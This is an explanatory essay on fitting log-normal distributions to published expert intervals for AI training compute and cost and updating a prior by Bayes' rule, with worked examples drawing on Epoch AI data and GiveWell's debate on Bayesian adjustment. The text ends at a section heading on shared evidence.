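# Combining Published Expert Intervals with Prior Estimates in Forecasts of AI Compute and Cost

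## From a published interval to a log-normal distribution

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Analysts use training compute to compare models by scale, the European Union's AI Act sets a threshold based on it, and together with hardware prices it largely determines what a training run costs. Few developers of the biggest models still publish the number, so outsiders estimate it. A candid estimate tends to be an interval whose ends differ by a factor of ten or a hundred.

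A forecaster who reads such an interval probably has a view already and must decide how much to change it. The usual method treats both views as probability distributions over the logarithm of the quantity, adds an assumption about how experts err, and combines the two with Bayes' rule, the probability rule for revising a belief on new evidence. The forecaster must first turn the published interval into a distribution. This takes only two lines of arithmetic, and most mistakes happen before it, when the forecaster misreads what the interval describes.

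In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a model and discloses nothing about its training. An expert publishes a 90% interval for its training compute, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP. A forecaster had already estimated an 80% interval of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. For scale, Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a large public database of machine-learning models, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

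### What the figures count, and why they are estimates

Under the counting rules in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of that database's documentation, a combined multiply-and-add counts as two operations, low-precision arithmetic counts the same as high-precision, and the total includes the training of any earlier model that the developer built upon. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they disclose. Its compute criterion, as quoted in *What Carries Forward?* (2026), covers all stages of training the final model and specifies one significant figure. Rounding to one significant figure changes the figure by at most a factor of 1.5, which is negligible compared with the intervals here.

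Neither convention covers the experiments, failed attempts and small trial models that come before the final run. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the compute for a model's whole development at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. Including this extra compute can reverse a comparison between models. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5 in its final run but probably more over its whole development.

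"Training cost" is defined even more loosely. Cottier and colleagues estimate GPT-4's at $40 million, counting electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run, or $800 million, counting the full purchase price of the hardware. Estimates based on cloud rental prices are, on average, about twice as large as those from the first method. Staff made up 29% to 49% of the development cost of the four well-known models for which they were counted. If an interval for "the cost of GPT-4" doesn't state its definition, a reader could therefore misread the cost by a factor of twenty, apart from any uncertainty in the estimate itself.

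Forecasters often have to estimate compute and cost because developers don't publish the figures. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Costa's *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examined 62 selected systems and found a compute figure for all 35 with downloadable weights, but none for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed 2026 release in the sample. Epoch AI's *Records*, which covers a larger set of models going back to 1950, gives training compute for 1,429 of 3,731 models (38%) and training cost for 225 (6%).

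### What a 90% interval claims

By convention a 90% interval is central. The expert gives 5% to values below the lower end and 5% to values above the upper end, so that the ends are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the expert's distribution. If the expert's probabilities are sound, nine in ten such intervals will contain the truth. (In practice fewer do, which calls for a correction of its own.)

An interval is not very informative without a stated probability. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a journalist in 2024 that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train and declined to be more specific. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses this exchange as evidence on costs. The standard deviation is 0.30 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) if he meant a 90% interval and 0.74 if he meant a 50% interval. He knew the real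 figure, so he quite possibly meant neither and was being deliberately vague.

It also matters whether the interval describes something that already exists or something that depends on future decisions. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so the number of operations used to train it is fixed. Epoch AI gives 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP as the 10th and 90th percentiles for that number. All the uncertainty is in what outsiders know, and one leaked document could remove it. In a model of when transformative AI might arrive, Epoch AI also uses an 80% interval of 0.0137% to 1.46% for the largest share of the world's yearly output that anyone might spend on a single training run. No document contains that answer, because it depends partly on decisions that nobody has made yet.

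An interval around a group's median opinion shows where that median lies, not how uncertain the quantity itself is. Suppose 200 specialists each guess a model's compute. The statistical interval around their median guess narrows roughly with the square root of the number of people asked, so with 20,000 specialists it would be ten times narrower. The median may not be any closer to the truth, since all of them may have read the same wrong rumour. A forecaster who uses this interval in the formulas below as if it described the model's compute will be far too confident. Polls can also produce intervals for the quantity itself. Epoch AI, for example, took several inputs to the same model from internal polls and used them as distributions over the quantities being estimated. A forecaster therefore needs to check how a published interval was produced.

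### Why the arithmetic uses logarithms

Compute estimates are products of several quantities. OpenAI reported that ImageGPT, an image model, took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. Epoch AI multiplies those 2,500 chip-days by 86,400 seconds per day, a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second, and an assumed utilisation of 0.3 (the fraction of its peak speed that the chip achieves), which gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the real utilisation was 0.45, this estimate is too low by a factor of 1.5, and the factor would be the same for a run a thousand times larger.

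Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so errors that multiplied now add. By the central limit theorem, a sum of several independent errors, none of which dominates, tends towards a normal distribution (a bell curve). This gives some reason to expect the logarithm of an estimate to be normally distributed around the logarithm of the true value, which means, by definition, that the estimate itself has a log-normal distribution. The argument makes this distribution plausible but doesn't prove it, and it is weaker when a single unknown, such as the length of the run, accounts for nearly all the uncertainty.

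A more basic problem with the ordinary scale is that it allows negative amounts of compute. The expert's interval runs from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP, with a central estimate of 10²⁷. The upper end is 9 × 10²⁷ above the centre, so a symmetric interval would have its lower end at −8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A normal distribution fitted to both published ends would have its centre at 5.05 × 10²⁷, about five times the expert's central estimate. It would also give 4.7% probability to values below zero, which is nearly all of the 5% that the expert meant for values under 10²⁶. On the logarithmic scale, the ends are 26 and 28, the middle is 27, and every value corresponds to a positive amount of compute.

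### The fit

Two numbers describe a log-normal distribution. Write m for the base-10 logarithm of the median and s for the standard deviation in orders of magnitude. Let L and U be the lower and upper ends, and let z be the number of standard deviations between the middle of a bell curve and the edge of the stated interval: 1.645 for 90%, 1.282 for 80%. The lower end is then at m − zs on the log scale and the upper end at m + zs. Adding the two equations gives m, and subtracting them gives s:

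m = (log₁₀ L + log₁₀ U) / 2

s = log₁₀(U/L) / (2z)

The median is the geometric mean of L and U, the square root of their product. The formula for s is standard for converting opinions into distributions. Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2006), in *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference*, apply it to bank losses in a more general form that divides by the difference between the two z values, so it also handles asymmetric pairs such as a 10th and a 95th percentile. *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) gives the same pair of equations for a medical expert's 5th and 95th percentiles. It warns that people judge extreme percentiles less well than moderate ones, but also notes that they find the moderate ones harder to think about.

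For the invented model, the expert's interval gives m = 27 and s = 2/3.29 = 0.61. The forecaster's gives m = 26.5, a median of 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and s = 1/2.563 = 0.39. The forecaster's interval is half as wide as the expert's on the log scale, but it covers less probability, so its s is about 64% of the expert's rather than half. Using the 90% value of z for both would have given the forecaster an s of 0.30, considerably overstating their certainty.

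Most software takes the parameters of a log-normal in natural logarithms, which are 2.303 times the base-10 values. Epoch AI's interval for the maximum share of world output is a good check, because the model's code is public. The formulas give m = −0.85 and s = 0.79 in base 10. Multiplied by 2.303, these become −1.96 and 1.82, which match the specification exactly. Entering 0.79 by mistake would give an 80% interval that extends a factor of 2.8 on either side of the median, instead of the source's factor of ten.

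When an estimate is a product, the medians multiply and the squares of s add, provided that the errors are independent. For example, Epoch AI's inputs for the cost of GPT-4.5's final run have 10th and 90th percentiles of 40,000 and 100,000 chips, 90 and 165 days, and $1.50 and $3 per chip-hour. The three values of s are 0.155, 0.103 and 0.117, which combine to 0.22 around a median of about $390 million, for an 80% interval of roughly $205 million to $750 million. Multiplying all the low ends together and then all the high ends gives $130 million to $1.19 billion, which is a 97% interval because independent inputs are unlikely to all be that low or all be that high at once.

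The fit also depends on which percentiles the ends of the interval represent, and people do not know their own 5th percentile precisely. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) suggests allowing for this, for instance by supposing that a reported percentile may really lie 2.5 points higher or lower. The ends of the expert's interval might then be anything from the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles to the 7.5th and 92.5th, and s could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.69, a range too wide to justify quoting s to three decimal places.

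### Where Epoch AI's estimates come from, and its three grades

Much of what forecasters know about undisclosed models comes from Epoch AI's database. If the developer reports training compute, Epoch AI uses that figure. Otherwise, it prefers to count operations. For each token (a word or fragment of a word), a forward pass through a network takes about two operations per connection, and the backward pass that adjusts the network takes about four. The common shortcut for estimating a language model's training compute is therefore to multiply six by the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, and the number of passes over the data.

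The alternative is to estimate compute from hardware use, as in the ImageGPT calculation. This is the second choice because it usually requires guessing utilisation, which is typically 30% to 50% for large runs. With good documentation, the two methods agree closely. For Meta's Llama 2-70B, Epoch AI gets 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP from chip-hours and 8.4 × 10²³ from counting operations, a gap of 9%.

For the most secretive developers, neither route is available, so analysts infer compute from performance. They take models whose compute they know, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each of many benchmarks, and read off the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model whose compute is undisclosed. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3 Opus, 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, comes from this method and is labelled "low-precision". The method assumes that the model turns compute into performance about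 as efficiently as the known ones, so Epoch AI restricts the comparison to models of similar efficiency where it can. The resulting estimates can't be used to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because they would only reproduce the curve used to make them.

Each record then gets a grade, and each grade stands for a 90% interval around the recorded value.

| Grade | 90% interval | s | What puts an estimate there |
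|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 either way | 0.29 | The developer reports the figures, or the only assumption is a mild one such as utilisation |
| Likely | factor of 10 either way | 0.61 | Some detail is ambiguous; for MedBERT, a medical language model, the unreported number format alone could shift compute by a factor of 4 |
| Speculative | factor of 31 either way | 0.91 | Nearly everything rests on plausible ranges for unreported inputs; GPT-4 is here, on second-hand reports of its hardware and duration |

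The invented expert's interval is thus exactly as wide as a "Likely" grade. The forecaster's s falls between "Confident" and "Likely".

The grades have three limitations. A grade describes the least certain of three recorded values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so a compute figure can be more certain than its grade implies, although Epoch AI notes that compute is typically the least certain of the three. The 90% definition dates only from June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, and should not be applied to older copies of the data. The database's front page, where most people will see the grades, describes records as "accurate within a factor" of 3, 10 or 30 without giving a probability. Read literally, that wording describes hard limits, from which s cannot be derived.

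Cost estimates start from compute or chip-hours and add uncertainty about prices. Cottier and colleagues estimated the combined uncertainty by simulation, drawing nearly every input from a log-normal distribution and measuring the spread of the resulting costs. For models trained on ordinary graphics processors, the 90% interval for hardware and energy cost ran from 0.3 to 4 times the median, an s of about 0.34. Google does not sell its own chips, so they have no market price, and the interval for models trained on them ran from 0.2 to 5 times the median, an s of about 0.42.

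### Median and mean

A log-normal distribution is symmetric on the log scale and badly lopsided on the ordinary one. A result ten times above the median adds far more to an average than a result ten times below takes away, so the mean exceeds the median:

mean = median × exp((2.303 s)² / 2)

The mean is about 1.25, 2.7 and 8.8 times the median for the three grades. For the invented model, the expert's median is 10²⁷ FLOP and the mean is 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The forecaster's median is 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the mean is 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

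Which one to use depends on the job. Suppose a public agency plans to pay for ten training runs, and for each an expert gives a 90% interval of $100 million to $10 billion. The median run costs $1 billion. The expected bill for all ten is about $27 billion, because expected costs add up and medians do not, and an agency that set aside $10 billion would probably run short. A budget for many projects, or for a stream of them over the years, needs the mean. (With a single run and a fixed ceiling, the useful number is a high percentile. The 90th is about $6 billion here.)

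The median is normally the right point forecast. The true value is as likely to fall above it as below, and it minimises the expected error when a factor of two too high counts the same as a factor of two too low. The mean of a "Likely" estimate will be too high three times in four, and the mean of a "Speculative" estimate will be too high 85% of the time. The mean is better when the forecast is scored by squared error in dollars or FLOP.

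The mean is also much less reliable than the median. In the agency's case, about 40% of the mean comes from outcomes above $10 billion, the expert's 95th percentile. For a "Speculative" estimate, the share from above the 95th percentile is two thirds. The expert gave that region 5% probability and said nothing else about it, so whoever fitted the curve had to assume its shape there. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* notes that infinitely many distributions satisfy the same few stated percentiles, and that their tails can differ widely. For example, a log-logistic distribution, which looks much like a log-normal but has a heavier tail, can have the same 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles as the expert's fit. Its mean is 3.9 times the median, compared with 2.7 for the log-normal. Rounding also changes the result: the mean of a "Speculative" estimate is 8.5, 8.8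 or 9.1 times the median, depending on whether "Speculative" means a factor of 30, 31 or a full one and a half orders of magnitude.

### When the stated median is off-centre

Some experts give a central figure as well as the two ends of an interval, which lets us check whether a log-normal fits. In the timelines model, Epoch AI gives one parameter a 15th percentile of 9.84, a median of 53.1 and an 85th percentile of 290. The geometric midpoint of the ends is 53.4, which is close to the median, so a log-normal is a reasonable fit.

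Suppose instead that the expert on the invented model had added a best guess of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to the same interval. That is half the midpoint, 10²⁷. The forecaster should first find out what "best guess" means. The expert might be quoting a mean, which on a log-normal lies well above the midpoint, or the single most likely value, which for this interval lies far below it, at 1.4 × 10²⁶. A gap between either of these and the midpoint would not be a sign of skew on the log scale. If the figure is a median, the two-number fit cannot match it.

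The simple repair is to use one spread below the median and another above. With the median at 26.70 on the log scale, the lower half gets s = 0.70/1.645 = 0.42 and the upper half s = 1.30/1.645 = 0.79. To simulate from this distribution, one draws a standard normal number, multiplies it by 0.42 if it is negative and by 0.79 if it is positive, and adds the result to 26.70. The distribution matches all three stated values. Its density jumps at the median, but this hardly matters for most purposes. The mean stays at about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP even though the median has halved, because the mean depends mostly on the upper end, which has not changed.

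Ignoring the skew can put a fitted percentile well away from the expert's value. dmi3kno (2019), a programmer who posted a short script on the problem, took an expert's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles as 8, 12 and 25. A fit built from log-normals matched the upper two but put the 10th percentile at 5.7. This is expected, because 25 is about 2.1 times 12, and a spread that is symmetric on the log scale must put the 10th percentile below the median by the same factor. A Myerson distribution, which generalises the log-normal and takes three percentiles as inputs, reproduced all three to within rounding.

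Other flexible families do the same job. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) uses the shifted log-logistic distribution, whose percentiles have an explicit formula. With M for the median and p for the probability level, the value at level p is

M + (σ/γ) × [(p/(1−p))^γ − 1]

where σ sets the width and γ the skew. For a 90% interval a little algebra gives γ as the natural logarithm of (U−M)/(M−L), divided by the natural logarithm of 19; for 80%, 19 becomes 9. On dmi3kno's three numbers γ is 0.54 and the fit is exact, though it also implies that no value below 6.2 is possible, which the expert never claimed. On the skewed version of the invented case γ comes to 1.08. Once γ reaches 1 this distribution has no finite mean. It matches everything that the expert stated, and anyone who used it to set a budget would get infinity.

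For compute and cost, a better-behaved choice is a quantile-parameterized distribution fitted on the log scale. *Nonparametric estimation of utility functions* (2018) describes this method from decision analysis, in which one writes the percentile function as a weighted sum of simple terms and solves for the weights. It also warns that the results depend entirely on the choice of terms. One convenient choice lets s vary with the probability level p, so that the logarithm of the value at p equals a + (b + cp) × z(p), where z(p) is the matching percentile of the standard normal distribution. Three percentiles give three linear equations. For the expert with the skewed interval, the solution is a = 26.70, b = 0.40 and c = 0.41, so the spread rises from 0.40 at the bottom of the range to 0.81 at the top. The resulting distribution has a finite mean and no jump in its density.

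All these repairs make it harder to combine an expert's estimate with a prior. The short formula for doing so holds only when both are normal on the log scale, so with a skewed fit the forecaster has to combine them numerically, on a grid or by simulation. The extra work is hardly worthwhile if the stated median lies within about a tenth of s from the midpoint, but it probably is in the skewed case above, where the median lies half of s away.

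## Updating a prior with a log-normal error model

A forecaster who has an m and an s for each view still needs an error model, which describes how far an expert's estimate tends to fall from the truth and in which direction. The forecaster can then use Bayes' rule to turn the prior (their distribution before considering the expert's interval) into the posterior (their distribution afterwards).

### The estimate as a measurement

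*Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of the field, recommends treating an expert's opinion as data. The forecaster doesn't know in advance what number the expert will give, so the number can be treated like an instrument reading. Bayes' rule then requires a likelihood, which is the probability of the expert giving that number under each possible true value. This likelihood expresses the forecaster's opinion of how good the expert is. A forecaster who thinks the expert is incompetent will leave their prior unchanged.

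In *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, the nuclear engineers Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) used the available experience, including near misses, to estimate how often reactor cores melt, then used Bayes' rule to update that estimate with the figure from a published safety study. According to Shirazi (2009), in *Data-Informed Calibration and Aggregation of Expert Judgment in a Bayesian Framework*, the same two engineers proposed two error models in 1986, one in which an estimate is the true value plus an error and one in which it is the true value multiplied by an error.

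Compute estimates require the multiplicative model because the errors in their inputs multiply. The model only makes sense for quantities with a true zero, such as FLOP and dollars. Fahrenheit and Celsius temperatures don't have one. Shirazi discusses a forecast of 78°F for a day that reaches 85°F, where the ratio of estimate to truth is 0.92 in Fahrenheit but 0.87 in Celsius, although the forecast is the same.

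### Deriving the posterior

Let T be the true training compute, X the expert's central estimate and E the error, so that X = T × E. Taking base-10 logarithms gives

mₑ = t + e

where mₑ is the logarithm of the expert's estimate, t the logarithm of the truth, and e a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation sₑ. The forecaster's prior for t is normal with mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀.

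The prior density at t is proportional to exp(−(t − m₀)² / 2s₀²). The likelihood, the density for the expert arriving at mₑ if the truth is t, is proportional to exp(−(mₑ − t)² / 2sₑ²). The forecaster knows mₑ but not t, and (mₑ − t)² equals (t − mₑ)², so the likelihood is also a bell curve in t, centred on mₑ. This symmetry lets a forecaster use the width of an expert's interval around the estimate as if it were the scatter of estimates around the truth.

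Bayes' rule multiplies the two densities, which adds their exponents. Apart from the factor of −½, the sum is

(t − m₀)² / s₀² + (t − mₑ)² / sₑ²

Expanding the squares and collecting powers of t gives

t² (1/s₀² + 1/sₑ²) − 2t (m₀/s₀² + mₑ/sₑ²) + terms without t

The terms without t only change the height of the curve, and they drop out when the forecaster rescales it to a total probability of one. A normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s has the exponent t²/s² − 2tm/s² plus a constant, so matching the coefficients gives the posterior:

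1/s² = 1/s₀² + 1/sₑ²

m = (m₀/s₀² + mₑ/sₑ²) / (1/s₀² + 1/sₑ²)

The quantity 1/s² is the precision. Precisions add, and the posterior m is the average of the two m's weighted by precision. An equivalent form is often handier:

m = m₀ + w(mₑ − m₀), with w = s₀² / (s₀² + sₑ²)

The update moves the forecaster's median a fraction w of the way to the expert's median on the logarithmic scale. For the hypothetical release in the previous section, where the forecaster had the narrower distribution, w is 0.29 and the posterior median is 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

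Shevchenko and Wüthrich use the same algebra with the roles swapped, taking the prior from an expert and the evidence from a bank's loss records. They also note that the update works one observation at a time, with each posterior serving as the prior for the next observation.

### A constructed example

The remaining sections use one invented case with rounder inputs. The forecaster's prior for a training run is 10²⁶ FLOP, with a 90% interval of a factor of 31 either way. The expert's estimate is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a 90% interval of a factor of 10 either way. These interval widths match Epoch AI's "Speculative" and "Likely" grades, respectively.

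| | Median (FLOP) | m | s | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 26.00 | 0.907 | 1.22 |
| Expert | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 26.70 | 0.608 | 2.71 |
| Posterior | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 26.48 | 0.505 | 3.92 |

The expert's estimate gets 69% of the weight. The posterior's 90% interval runs from 4.5 × 10²⁵ to 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of 6.8 on either side of the median.

The prior density at the expert's median, 5 × 10²⁶, is 0.74 times its peak. If the truth were 10²⁶, the forecaster's original median, the likelihood of the expert's figure would be 0.52 times its peak. Multiplying prior by likelihood therefore gives 0.74 at the expert's median and 0.52 at the forecaster's. At 3.0 × 10²⁶ the prior is 0.87 times its peak and the likelihood 0.94 times its peak, and their product, 0.81, is the highest at any value.

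The update triples the median but lowers the upper end of the 90% interval from 3.1 × 10²⁷ to 2.1 × 10²⁷. The probability of a run above 10²⁷ rises only slightly, from 13.5% to 15%. The mean falls from 8.8 × 10²⁶ to 6.0 × 10²⁶, even though the expert's figures alone would give a mean of 1.3 × 10²⁷. This happens because the mean of a log-normal depends heavily on s, which the update has reduced. Under the model, a forecaster who budgets by the mean would therefore be correct to cut the budget by a third after receiving a higher estimate from an expert.

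In the next table, both medians stay fixed and the widths vary. Each cell gives the posterior median and the factor by which to divide and multiply it to get the ends of the 90% interval.

| | Expert within a factor of 3 | Expert within a factor of 10 | Expert within a factor of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior within a factor of 3 | 2.2 × 10²⁶, factor 2.2 | 1.3 × 10²⁶, factor 2.7 | 1.2 × 10²⁶, factor 2.8 |
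| Prior within a factor of 10 | 3.7 × 10²⁶, factor 2.7 | 2.2 × 10²⁶, factor 5.1 | 1.6 × 10²⁶, factor 6.8 |
| Prior within a factor of 31 | 4.3 × 10²⁶, factor 2.8 | 3.0 × 10²⁶, factor 6.8 | 2.2 × 10²⁶, factor 11 |

When the two widths are equal, the posterior median is the geometric mean of the two estimates. Swapping unequal widths changes the posterior's median but not its width. The median is 1.6 × 10²⁶ with a prior within a factor of 10 and an expert within a factor of 31, and 3.0 × 10²⁶ with those widths reversed. The posterior is narrower than either input in every cell, even where the two sources disagree by more than the narrower one would suggest.

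### What the formula assumes

The derivation uses four assumptions, and the example gives some idea of what each is worth.

- The expert's error is independent of the forecaster's. If both relied on the same leaked chip count, they have less evidence between them than the formula supposes, and the posterior is too narrow.
- The expert has no systematic bias. If experts of this kind run high by a factor of two, the forecaster should halve the 5 × 10²⁶ before updating, which brings the posterior median down to 1.9 × 10²⁶. (Picking the highest of several estimates creates a bias of its own.)
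- The stated widths are honest. If the expert's interval ought to be twice as wide on the log scale, a factor of 100 either way, the posterior median is 1.8 × 10²⁶ and its 90% interval is a factor of 16 either way.
- Both distributions have normal tails on the log scale. The gap between m₀ and mₑ doesn't appear in the formula for s, so an expert who disagreed by a factor of a million would leave the forecaster just as confident as one who agreed. Thicker tails change this.

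*When should the inverse-variance method be applied to distributions?* (Grilo, 2022) gives a small example in which the short formula and Bayes' rule disagree because neither distribution is normal. The values 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8 are equally likely under one source's distribution, and 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 are equally likely under the other's. Weighting the two means by precision gives 5.1. Multiplying the probabilities value by value, as Bayes' rule requires if the sources are independent, leaves only 4, 6 and 8, whose mean is 6. For compute, the same calculation multiplies the prior by the likelihood at each point on a grid of a few hundred values of t.

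### GiveWell's adjustment

Many people who use this method for rough forecasts learned it from an argument about charity. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) argues against taking a rough estimate at face value, even if it is as likely to be too low as too high. The estimate should move a person only part of the way from what they already had reason to believe, and the rougher it is, the less it should move them. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, had often met calculations in which a string of guesses implied that a programme was spectacularly cost-effective. Defenders of these calculations admitted that the results were rough, but still took them at face value because they thought the errors were equally likely in either direction.

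The post's simplest illustration is BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by reader ratings. The site gave every beer ten imaginary ratings at the overall average of 3.66, so a beer with three five-star ratings scored 3.97 and one with a hundred scored 4.88. This is a form of precision weighting, because the precision of an average is proportional to the number of independent ratings. In the constructed example, the expert's precision is 2.2 times the prior's, so the prior gets a little under half the weight of the expert's estimate.

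Most estimates don't come with a number of ratings, so GiveWell asked Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, to work out the general case. His two-page derivation, which GiveWell hosts, follows the same steps as the one above. Its example uses men's heights, assumed to have a mean of 69 inches and a standard deviation of 3. Someone measures two men with an instrument whose error has a standard deviation of 30 inches, and gets 100 inches for Allan and 20 for Bob. The posterior estimates are 69.3 and 68.5 inches. They are nearly equal, even though one measurement was five times the other, because the standard deviation of the instrument's error is ten times that of the prior.

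GiveWell warns that people often multiply an estimate that seems too optimistic by some discount, such as 10% or 20%. Under the formula, the right discount depends on the width of the estimate, the width of the prior and the distance between them. In the constructed example, the correct multiplier on the expert's figure is 0.61. It would be 0.45 if the expert were as uncertain as the forecaster, and above 1 if the expert's estimate were below the prior.

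Under this formula, a bolder claim can shift the estimate less than a modest one. Suppose the prior has an s of 1, and an expert's estimate lies X orders of magnitude above it with an s of X. The posterior m then rises by X/(X² + 1), which is 0.5 for one order of magnitude and 0.3 for three. GiveWell used this to dismiss extravagant promises made without evidence. In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord accepted adjusting towards a prior in general, but objected that the distributions in such extreme cases aren't normal or log-normal.

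### A median of one, not a mean of one

The derivation that GiveWell hosts mistakenly gives a mean of one to a log-normal error whose logarithm has a mean of zero, and so treats the measurement as "unbiased". The error's median is one, and its mean is 2.7 at the width of the constructed expert's interval.

A reader, Guy Srinivasan, pointed this out in a comment on the blog post in September 2011. He had taken "unbiased" to mean that estimates average out to the truth, and when he reworked the numbers on that basis, the qualitative conclusion still held. The reply was that Amodei presumably meant the median, which is consistent with the rest of the document.

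The formula requires the expert's estimate to be a median and the errors to have a median of one. If the constructed expert's errors instead had a mean of one, the typical estimate would be only 0.38 times the truth, and occasional large overestimates would raise the average. The forecaster would need to multiply 5 × 10²⁶ by 2.7 before updating, and the posterior median would be 6.0 × 10²⁶. If the errors have a median of one but the published 5 × 10²⁶ is the mean of the expert's distribution, the forecaster must divide by 2.7, and the posterior median is 1.5 × 10²⁶. These two readings of one loosely worded estimate give posterior medians that differ by a factor of four, which is too much to ignore in a forecast of compute.

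### Whether the prior only relocates the guesswork

A former GiveWell analyst made the best-known case against Bayesian adjustment in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*. The essay accepts that the method may work very well for an organisation with long records of its past estimates and their outcomes. Charities seldom have such records, so people make up a prior. The essay calls this a "wrong-way reduction", a borrowed term for replacing a hard problem with an easy procedure that needs an input nobody has. It argues that not knowing how likely something is doesn't give a person a probability distribution, and that writing one down makes a hunch seem more rigorous than it is.

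The original post and its comments support much of this. GiveWell admits that nobody can say whether a deworming charity should be grouped with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general. When BeerAdvocate reduced its number of imaginary ratings, its rankings changed dramatically. David Barry, a commenter, calculated the typical cost of saving a life, assuming that a published $100 estimate was among the best 5% of programmes. He got $4,500 if the middle 95% of programmes spanned four orders of magnitude, and $260 if they spanned one. Amodei himself commented that the adjustment served to show that naive estimates mislead, but was much harder to use for a precise calculation.

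One reply is that a forecaster who declines to choose a prior still has one. Adopting the expert's 5 × 10²⁶ unchanged gives the same answer as using the formula with an infinitely wide prior, under which 10³² FLOP was as plausible beforehand as 10²⁶. That is implausible, because the largest data centre now known would need about 5,000 years at 40% utilisation to perform 10³² operations. GiveWell makes the same point about people who cite a weak prior as a reason to take rough estimates literally.

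The update also shrinks mistakes in the prior. In the constructed example the prior has 31% of the weight, so a prior median that is wrong by a factor of ten makes the posterior median wrong by a factor of two. Barry defended formal priors on the grounds that writing them down shows people where they disagree and how much the disagreement matters. This seems right to me for compute, where the objection is also weaker because compute has the records that charity lacks.

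In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, GiveWell later rejected a proposal to penalise uncertain programmes, reasoning that most of its inputs already reflect its posterior beliefs and a further penalty would over-correct. It prefers to make sceptical adjustments to the inputs themselves. Another option is to remove those adjustments and move the result towards a programme-specific prior, which GiveWell ranks above basing decisions on a fixed percentile. An expert on compute may likewise have looked at the industry trend before publishing. If the constructed expert had already combined the evidence with the forecaster's exact prior, the right posterior would be the expert's own distribution, and updating from the prior again would wrongly pull the median down to 3.0 × 10²⁶.

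### Building a prior for training compute

The simplest prior comes from a trend. In 2024 Epoch AI found similar growth rates in four different sets of models and recommended 4 to 5 times a year as the baseline expectation for training compute, before any allowance for bottlenecks or speed-ups. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* now gives 5 times a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, for frontier language models since 2020. The forecaster picks a known run as an anchor and moves along the trend. Suppose the constructed model came out at about the same time as Grok 4, from a developer whose runs usually trail the largest by a year. Dividing Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by 5 gives the prior median of 10²⁶ FLOP.

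The width takes more care. Epoch AI attaches a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year to the growth rate, and over one year this amounts to a factor of only about 1.2 either way. That interval describes the slope of the line, whereas the prior has to describe a single model, which may lie far from the line. With invented but plausible inputs, the parts might be:

- the developer's lag, anywhere from zero to two years (s = 0.42)
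- the anchor's own compute, known within a factor of 3 (s = 0.29)
- the scatter of individual models around the trend, a factor of 17 either way (s = 0.75)

Adding the squares and taking the square root gives an s of 0.91, which corresponds to the factor of 31 in the example. Including the uncertainty in the slope would change the factor by about 1%.

The other approach starts from comparable models. Epoch AI publishes a table of models with their compute and publication dates, starting in 2010 with a network that took 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Grok 4 took twelve orders of magnitude more, so the forecaster must first adjust every model to the date of the run in question, multiplying the compute of a model from a year earlier by five. Suppose five comparable models come to 2 × 10²⁵, 4 × 10²⁵, 10²⁶, 2.5 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP after this adjustment. The mean of their logarithms is 26.0 and the standard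 deviation is 0.57, which suggests a 90% interval of a factor of 8.6 either way. Five models are too few to estimate either number precisely, and the standard correction for predicting a sixth (Student's t distribution) widens the factor to 21. A log-normal prior of that width would give the constructed example a posterior median of 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 3.0 × 10²⁶.

The choice of comparables affects the prior's level more than its slope. Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference in growth rate between the top 5, top 10 and top 15 models, but the fifteenth-largest run is by definition smaller than the fifth. Because of differences in disclosure, comparables with known compute will also over-represent open models, which may have used less. A forecaster who suspects this bias can raise m₀ or s₀, but should decide before looking at the expert's figure.

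We can check the prior's upper tail against existing hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre is equivalent to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a 100-day run there would perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The constructed prior puts 3% of its probability above that, which is tolerable for a prior this vague. If it put 20% there, its upper half would need to be narrower.

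## When the expert and the forecaster share evidence

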